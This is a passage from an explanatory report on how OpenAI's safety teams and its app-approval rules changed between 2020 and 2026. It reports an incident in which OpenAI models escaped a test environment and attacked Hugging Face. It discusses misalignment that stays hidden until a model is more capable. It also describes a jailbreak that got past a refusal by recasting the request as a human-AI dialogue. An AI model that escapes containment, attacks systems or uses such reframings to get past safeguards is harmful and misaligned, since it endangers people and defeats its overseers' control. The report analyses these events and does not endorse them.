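The overlap was greatest in research and publications. For daily work, OpenAI needed people to do several quite different jobs:

| Staff | A typical question | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| Product safety | May a customer sell a tool that writes 20 tweets at once? | A rule or a decision about one product |
| Trust and safety | Is this account writing medical spam? | A warning or a closed account |
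| Policy research | How might propagandists use the next model? | A study or advice on its release |
| Alignment research | How can training make a model do what people intend? | A method or a new model |

Customers expected an answer to a review request within days, whereas a research project can take months and still fail. If the same seven people had done both jobs, urgent customer requests would probably have displaced much of the research.

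They also require different information. An investigator can see that one account has requested 50,000 advertisements for vitamins and that it belongs to someone OpenAI has already banned. A model can't infer either fact from a single prompt, however it is trained.

Alignment researchers were working on problems that customer rules could not solve. Hilton distinguished practical alignment, which tries to make the models OpenAI already sells behave as intended, from scalable alignment, which develops methods for models that people can no longer supervise unaided. One of his examples of alignment research was a project on summarising books. The model summarised short passages and then combined the summaries, so a person could check one step without reading the whole book. This helps people judge work that is too long or difficult to check directly, but it has little to do with deciding which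 customers may use a summariser.

Practical alignment is the kind of alignment work closest to product safety. When a model writes a slur that nobody requested, an alignment researcher might retrain the model, while product safety staff might require a filter. Either can work, but a filter is usually faster. Hilton wrote that the practical and scalable alignment teams worked closely together. He did not say how closely either team worked with the staff who reviewed applications.

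### Did "safety" come to mean policing customers?

In 2022 Hilton listed Applied Safety and Trust and Safety with Alignment, Policy Research, Security and two other teams whose work seemed to him useful for reducing existential risk. He also believed that OpenAI sold access to its models partly to learn about safety. On this view, policing spammers is useful in itself and teaches a company how to control systems that could do much more damage.

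Campbell made a related argument in May 2026, when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she said Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its search engine Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She did not consider that model a large risk, but she wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents early so that people would reliably follow its safety processes when the technology became more powerful.

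This is a good argument for having staff whose main job is to run such processes, but it is less convincing as a guide to dividing a limited budget. Even in his favourable 2022 post, Hilton wrote that OpenAI should focus more on alignment, and that additional alignment research, especially on scalable methods, would benefit society much more than additional capabilities research.

Critics answered that OpenAI's safety work made the company look more careful than it was. Adam Scholl wrote that Hilton's post had an effect much like "safetywashing", whether or not Hilton intended it. Scholl thought the post mostly refuted positions that hardly anyone held, and so appeared to engage with criticism without doing so. Another commenter complained that OpenAI often presented its AI ethics work, such as training a model not to offend people, as important alignment work, but made an exception for OpenAI's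 recent post on its approach to alignment.

The second complaint was about polite models, but it also applies to closed accounts. OpenAI's use-case guidelines defined safety very broadly, and its "safety specialists" decided whether marketing tools could launch. A company could employ many people on safety in this sense while doing almost nothing about models that nobody can supervise. OpenAI was not such a company in 2022, when it had about 30 alignment researchers, but a single total for "safety staff" would not have shown this.

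The critics' more serious argument was that OpenAI might not see misalignment early enough to correct it. When spammers get around a rule, their spam may show up in the logs, and OpenAI can change the rule. One commenter argued that alignment is unusually hard because a system can look fine early on and go wrong later, when it is more capable, and that OpenAI acted as if there were no problem unless it could see one. If the commenter is right, years of policing customers are poor preparation for dealing with a misaligned system.

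Others in the discussion disagreed. One expected some evidence of models seeking power before it was too late, and noted that alignment researchers were divided on the question. They also doubted that there would be only one chance to get alignment right, because engineers usually practise on something similar first, as they did with the many related missions before the first Moon landing. The disagreement is therefore about how closely today's models resemble the dangerous ones.

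An incident in 2026 gives some support to the more optimistic side. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. At least some misalignment therefore becomes visible while people can still respond, and containing it takes security and monitoring as well as better training. The incident cannot show how many failures remain hidden, which was the critics' main concern.

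The critics had better evidence for their claims about which work would survive in a growing company. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports Campbell's testimony that OpenAI shifted its focus from research toward commercial products during her years there. OpenAI dissolved her AGI Readiness team, which considered the risks of AGI, and the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. Campbell left because she saw no other role there that would let her do the work she wanted, and said it would be hard for OpenAI to achieve its mission "without that kind of work being done".

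Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness, but she conceded to OpenAI's lawyers that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than that of Musk's company, xAI. Her account still suggests a practical difference between the jobs. If a company stops reviewing harmful products or closing abusive accounts, it may soon hear from customers, journalists and regulators, but it can neglect research on future systems for years before anyone outside notices.

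### OpenAI's safety groups in 2026

Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, described a much larger organisation to the same court. According to The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), he listed these groups:

- **Safety systems:** guardrails and evaluations
- **Preparedness:** OpenAI's framework for severe risks from its models
- **Alignment:** training models in line with human values
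- **Model policy:** the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave
- **Other teams:** investigations

Kolter said that other teams had taken over some of the research of the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams.

His 200 people can't be compared directly with Hilton's 30 alignment researchers, because the 200 include people working on guardrails, investigations and other areas that Hilton did not count. The model policy team has no obvious counterpart on Hilton's list. OpenAI's written rules in 2021 mostly covered what customers could do, whereas the Model Spec describes how the model should behave, so writing policy has become part of training.

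OpenAI rearranged these groups within months. In July 2026 it put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had made its safety organisation report to a research leader. In December 2020, by contrast, Adler's product safety work came under Murati, on the applied side.

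Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems who left during the July reorganisation, joined in 2021 as an AI safety analyst. Like Adler and Campbell, he moved between kinds of safety work, later working on model alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it. The company told Constantin that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI's ability to improve itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

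By November, OpenAI was treating misuse and misalignment as parts of one process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) covers protection against both under one heading, external deployment. Before that stage, OpenAI keeps models in isolated test environments during research, then tests their alignment and closely monitors their behaviour while its staff use them. In 2021 it had built monitoring to find customers who broke the rules, and it now also monitors its own models before customers have access to them.

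## The end of approval before launch in 2022, and where approval survives

At the start of 2022, developers who wanted to launch a GPT-3 application had to send OpenAI a form and a video and wait for approval. By 9 November, they no longer had to tell OpenAI about the application. OpenAI dropped these requirements in stages and relied on monitoring customers' traffic instead.

### From approval to monitoring

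In the changelog to its usage policies, OpenAI described each step in a sentence or two:

| 2022 | What OpenAI changed | What developers still needed before launch |
|---|---|---|
| 19 January | Simplified its rules for tools that write marketing copy or articles | A long form, a video and approval |
| 9 March | Reorganised its guidelines as "App Review" | Approval, probably with a shorter form |
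| 7 June | Sorted applications into categories, with requirements for each | Approval |
| 25 October | Let developers launch as soon as they had submitted the form | The form, including a promise to follow the rules |
| 9 November | Stopped requiring developers to register applications | No form or approval |

OpenAI gave no reason for the January change. Six weeks later it reported that limits on output length had little effect on violations, so it may already have decided that some of its rules for writing tools were not worth keeping.

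Even with the June categories, some developers couldn't tell what OpenAI expected before they built anything. In the forum thread *How to get a review of an app idea before it's built?*, a developer planning a storytelling application with fantasy violence wanted an opinion on the idea first. People in the thread thought that fantasy violence, or perhaps any chatbot, might count as "high risk", but nobody was sure. The developer eventually got help by e-mailing OpenAI's support address.

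In October OpenAI also announced an "outcomes-based approach" but did not define the term in the changelog. The term probably meant judging an application by the text it produced and the harm it did rather than by its type.

The registration form from about this time was much shorter than the old one. OpenAI asked for a description of about two sentences and one recording of less than two minutes. It no longer asked applicants to show how the product handled an inappropriate input or to say how much text users could enter and receive. Developers had to confirm that they complied with the use-case policy. OpenAI "strongly" recommended its safety best practices but did not require them.

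They also had to confirm that they were sending end-user IDs, codes attached to each request to show which of the application's users made it. If OpenAI found 500 requests for racist text from one application, it could use the IDs to tell whether they came from 500 people or from one. If they came from one, OpenAI could ask the customer to block that person instead of threatening to cut off the whole product, as it had with AI Dungeon.

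Two weeks later OpenAI dropped the form as well. It said it would look for violations with "a combination of automated and manual methods".

### Launching at one's own risk

Developers on OpenAI's forum welcomed the October change but saw a drawback. In the thread *New Open AI App Review Process*, one called it "a sort of self-assessment". Another worried about spending months on a product and learning only after release that they had misunderstood the rules. A third wanted OpenAI to approve ideas in principle before launch, and someone replied that the old system had worked that way and caused long delays.

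Review could take much longer than the two business days OpenAI had described as typical. In *Sent In The Form For Application Approval Months Ago With No Response*, a developer had waited nearly two months for an answer. The developer was reluctant to complain in public but did so because it "seemed like it was the only thing that worked last time". Another user explained that OpenAI had abolished application review the month before.

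After ending pre-launch review, OpenAI had to find forbidden products once people were already using them. Under the old system, it would have rejected a tweet generator before launch if the developer had described it honestly. Without a form, OpenAI had to recognise the product from its traffic. A content filter would not have flagged polite tweets, but OpenAI could recognise the generator if thousands of requests contained the same instruction to write 20 tweets, followed by a different topic each time.

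Rules about text are therefore easier to enforce through monitoring than rules about types of product, and OpenAI's later policies contain fewer product rules. The October 2025 policy does not mention tweet generators or open-ended chatbots.

### What OpenAI said about the change

OpenAI explained the decision on 1 March 2023, the day it made ChatGPT's model available through its API. It wrote in *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* that better automated monitoring had "unlocked" the removal of review. In TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*, a spokesperson said OpenAI had ended review because it had approved "the overwhelming majority of apps" and its monitoring had improved significantly over the preceding year. TechCrunch reported the end of review as new, although OpenAI had stopped requiring registration almost four months earlier.

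The spokesperson's remark is the closest thing to an approval rate that OpenAI has published. If reviewers approved 950 of every 1,000 applications, for example, they had to review all 1,000 to stop 50. But an approval rate doesn't capture everything that review achieved. Developers could read the rules before applying, and some, like the Polish team with the copywriting tool, gave up without asking for approval. OpenAI also told applicants how to fix their products, so review probably made some of the approved products safer.

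The claim about monitoring is plausible but hard to check, since OpenAI published no figures on how many violations it caught before and after the October change. It had released its moderation endpoint 11 weeks before the change. That classifier did not cover spam, for example, so OpenAI also needed other methods, such as looking for unusual volumes.

On the same day in March, OpenAI also announced that it would limit the API customer data it kept for monitoring to 30 days by default. Staff investigating an account would normally have had only about a month of its traffic to examine.

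OpenAI thought monitoring allowed it to end review, and it wanted to do so partly to please developers. Greg Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, told TechCrunch that one of the company's biggest concerns was how to become "super friendly to developers". Sam Altman announced the end of review together with "more developer-friendly" terms and policies in a tweet quoted by Gizmodo (2023).

### More customers, better models and looser rivals

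The remaining explanations are partly inference. Growth is an obvious one, because staff had to look at every form, while software could check the traffic of any number of apps. When OpenAI ended its waitlist in November 2021, VentureBeat quoted it as expecting to "continue streamlining the process for developers", so it was planning to simplify review a year before ending it. TechCrunch added that automation would let OpenAI accept more customers while it was under pressure to make a profit. OpenAI hasn't said how many forms it was receiving, so it is unclear how close its reviewers were to being overwhelmed.

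OpenAI had also trained its models to behave better. Steven Adler told The Cognitive Revolution that this left developers with less filtering to do. After an instruction-following model became the API's default in January 2022, a careless developer was less likely to ship a product that insulted its users unprompted. This was a good reason to ask less of well-meaning developers, but it did not protect against developers who wanted abusive text, because the new models also followed harmful instructions better.

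Adler agreed with his interviewer, Nathan Labenz, that OpenAI had become more permissive over the years. He put this down partly to more precise tools and partly to "a philosophical change", since OpenAI gave weight to what its competitors allowed.

Some of OpenAI's rivals had looser approval requirements in 2021 and 2022. AI21 Labs let anyone sign up and reviewed only applications for large audiences, and people could run open models without anyone's approval. Cohere, however, also required approval at first. Adler did not name the competitors he had in mind or say that competition ended the review. His account is good evidence that rivals influenced OpenAI's rules in general, but it only suggests that they influenced this decision.

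Adler found it reasonable enough to argue that copying a rival's looser rule adds little harm. But the argument assumes that the rival's model is about as good and as cheap, and that the rival will keep its rule whatever OpenAI does. If each company would have kept a safeguard as long as the other did, they are together responsible for much more harm than either counts when deciding alone.

Labenz asked whether AI companies were instead in a "race to the top", competing to be more responsible. Adler said nobody should rely on that, because a company that is losing badly may take bigger risks to catch up. He saw no real protection against this.

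### ChatGPT, three weeks later

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, three weeks after ending registration. It was an open-ended chatbot for the general public, a kind of product that OpenAI had barred its customers from building because of the risks of attachment, misuse and bad advice.

Customers had the technical means to build something like ChatGPT much earlier. Adler told The Cognitive Revolution that people could have made their own version in the Playground, though it would have taken a lot of work and ChatGPT's model was better than the models they had. The rules were one reason nobody could easily turn such an experiment into a product.

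OpenAI could answer that it was now dealing with a different kind of model. Adler had described GPT-3 as "unhinged", while OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to turn down some requests. Kopytoff (2023), in *‘I can’t answer that’*, reported on guidelines that OpenAI published that February. ChatGPT was supposed to decline requests for pornography and, on subjects like racism, to describe other people's views without judging one group as better than another.

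Labenz had tested early versions of GPT-4 for OpenAI. One version with added safety training refused to explain how to kill as many people as possible, but answered when he rewrote the question as a dialogue between a human and an AI. He said ChatGPT's refusals were much better, although users soon found ways around those too. According to Adler, OpenAI held GPT-4 back because its safeguards were not ready, and launched ChatGPT with a weaker model.

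OpenAI also controlled ChatGPT directly. Users had accounts with OpenAI, so it could ban one abusive user without shutting down someone else's company. It could change the product overnight, whereas it had to negotiate with Latitude and Jason Rohrer over changes to theirs.

Direct control cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI soon let customers build such products too. In March 2023 it sold them the same model that ChatGPT used. Snap, one of the first customers, gave subscribers to its messaging app Snapchat a "friendly, customizable chatbot" called My AI, which could make recommendations or write a haiku for a friend. The model cost $0.002 per 1,000 tokens, a tenth of the price of OpenAI's existing GPT-3.5 models. A dollar was then enough to generate about 7,000 tweets, compared with fewer than 300 at the first GPT-3 prices. Cost therefore became even less of an obstacle to spammers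 just as OpenAI stopped asking customers what they were building.

OpenAI therefore seems to have changed its mind about open-ended chatbots rather than reserved them for itself. Exactly when is unclear, because no changelog entry mentions chatbots. Better refusals made misuse harder, and the model could decline to give some kinds of advice. Neither the new model nor direct control did much to keep users from becoming attached, since a polite, reliable chatbot may be easier to become attached to than an erratic one. Developers who had lost products over that risk had good reason to find the release inconsistent.

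### Microsoft kept the form

Microsoft kept requiring customers to describe how they planned to use the same models long after OpenAI had stopped. In November 2021, it announced Azure OpenAI Service, through which it would sell access to the models. According to the announcement, *New Azure OpenAI Service combines access to powerful GPT-3 language models*, Microsoft would at first invite only customers with "well-defined use cases" and a strategy for using the technology responsibly.

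In May 2022 Microsoft let other customers apply, as its *Build* explains. One early customer, the used-car seller CarMax, used the model to turn 100,000 customer reviews into 5,000 summaries. People checked the summaries before CarMax published them, which Microsoft described as an important way to meet its criteria. OpenAI's reviewers had found similar narrow applications with human review the easiest to approve.

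Microsoft declared Azure OpenAI Service "generally available" in January 2023, two months after OpenAI ended registration. Developers still had to apply and describe their intended use, according to Microsoft's *General availability of Azure OpenAI Service expands access*. Microsoft's *Describe Azure OpenAI's access and responsible AI policies* shows that at one point they had to register twice, once to experiment and again before production. OpenAI had used the same two stages in 2020.

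Under Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*, the policy in force in July 2024, only approved business customers and partners could use the service. They had to select their use cases from a list, could use the service only for those, and had to submit another form to add one. The general requirement ended that summer. Microsoft staff were still directing people to the form in July, when shitrit (2024) complained about broken links in the thread *Azure OpenAI registration forms are closed or not working*. By 24 September, another customer in the thread had quoted new documentation under which all Azure customers were eligible.

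Microsoft kept approval for almost two years longer than OpenAI for largely the same models, so better-behaved models alone can't explain why OpenAI stopped. The difference between the companies' customers probably mattered more. A large business that already has a Microsoft account manager may be willing to fill out another form, while an independent developer is more likely to choose another provider. People Microsoft turned away could also sign up with OpenAI, so Microsoft's review did little to keep GPT-3.5 from them.

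Microsoft has kept approval in a few places:

- **New models:** In late 2024 customers had to register for OpenAI's o1 models, which were designed to spend more time on hard problems, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service*.
- **Weaker safeguards:** Under its 2026 policy, Microsoft lets all customers adjust how strict its filters are, but they need approval to switch the filters off or change the monitoring for abuse.
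- **Government:** On the form stored in September 2025 as Microsoft's *Request access to Azure OpenAI Service for Azure Government Cloud*, government customers still had to register every use case.

In November 2024, soon after it ended general registration, Microsoft began using language models to review text that its classifiers had flagged, with people intervening when necessary. Like OpenAI, it was shifting its effort from reviewing applications to monitoring traffic.

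### Uses that OpenAI still reviews

OpenAI kept one requirement that closely resembles the old use-case review. Its October 2025 policy forbids using its services for national security or intelligence without its "review and approval". Prior approval makes sense when the text gives little indication of its purpose. For example, a summary of satellite reports may help a government plan disaster relief or choose targets for an attack, and a classifier could not identify the purpose from the summary.

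OpenAI also reviews applications that developers want to offer inside ChatGPT. *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* asks developers to submit testing guidelines and other details, and says they can then track whether OpenAI has approved the application. It describes the strongest applications as "tightly scoped", a quality that would also have helped developers get approval in 2020. This review is more like a phone app store's, because developers can still sell applications built on the API elsewhere without it.

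Delays have returned too. In *I submitted an app, how long should the review process take?*, one developer describes applying in December 2025, getting an acknowledgement in January and a rejection on 2 March. Others in the thread expected the process to speed up.

### Vetting the user

For cybersecurity, OpenAI now vets people and organisations. It introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and expanded it in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Individuals who verify their identity through an automated check get models that refuse fewer requests about security, and those who provide more evidence that they are defenders can apply for higher tiers.

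Customers in the highest tiers can use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI trained to be more permissive. For example, it can help analyse a compiled program for weaknesses or malicious functions without the source code. That is useful both to a company protecting its network and to a criminal trying to break in. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes the scheme as a shift from restricting what models can do to checking who gets their most sensitive abilities.

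OpenAI's 2020 questionnaire included a question about end users, but the reviewers mainly wanted to know what a product could do. If they approved a tool that could only sort support tickets, it hardly mattered who used it. When OpenAI vets a user instead of a product, the task is much more open. A security researcher may need help with a hundred different programs and cannot list them in advance, so OpenAI has to judge whether the researcher is likely to use the answers responsibly.

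Vetting applications also carries different risks from vetting users. A developer could get a harmless application approved and then change it, whereas an approved researcher can misuse their access or have their account stolen. OpenAI therefore required individual members using its most capable and permissive cyber models to turn on stronger account security from 1 June 2026. It still blocks approved users from activities such as stealing passwords, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems.

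OpenAI also wants to see what people do with its permissive models. It may restrict these models for customers who have arranged for OpenAI not to keep their data, or who reach the models through another company's platform. Identity checks are less useful if OpenAI cannot later connect a person with their requests.

OpenAI wrote that it did not want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised clear criteria and more automation. This partly addresses the complaint that its reviewers in 2020 had too much discretion. But OpenAI still chooses the criteria, and a capable amateur without an employer or published work may find it harder than a security company to qualify for the higher tiers.

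### A pause on general release

Anthropic took a more restrictive step on 30 November 2026, when it paused the general release of new frontier (most advanced) models until its misuse filters improve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that whether someone can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reports that the company wanted its safety and security measures to keep up with development.

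Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, signed OpenAI's February 2019 announcement that it was withholding the full GPT-2. OpenAI then had no filters or customer accounts. In March 2023 it cited better monitoring as a reason it had stopped reviewing applications. Anthropic has both filters and accounts, but decided that its filters were not yet good enough for its next models. It is holding those models back whatever a customer plans to build, so an ordinary customer cannot get access by describing a harmless product.
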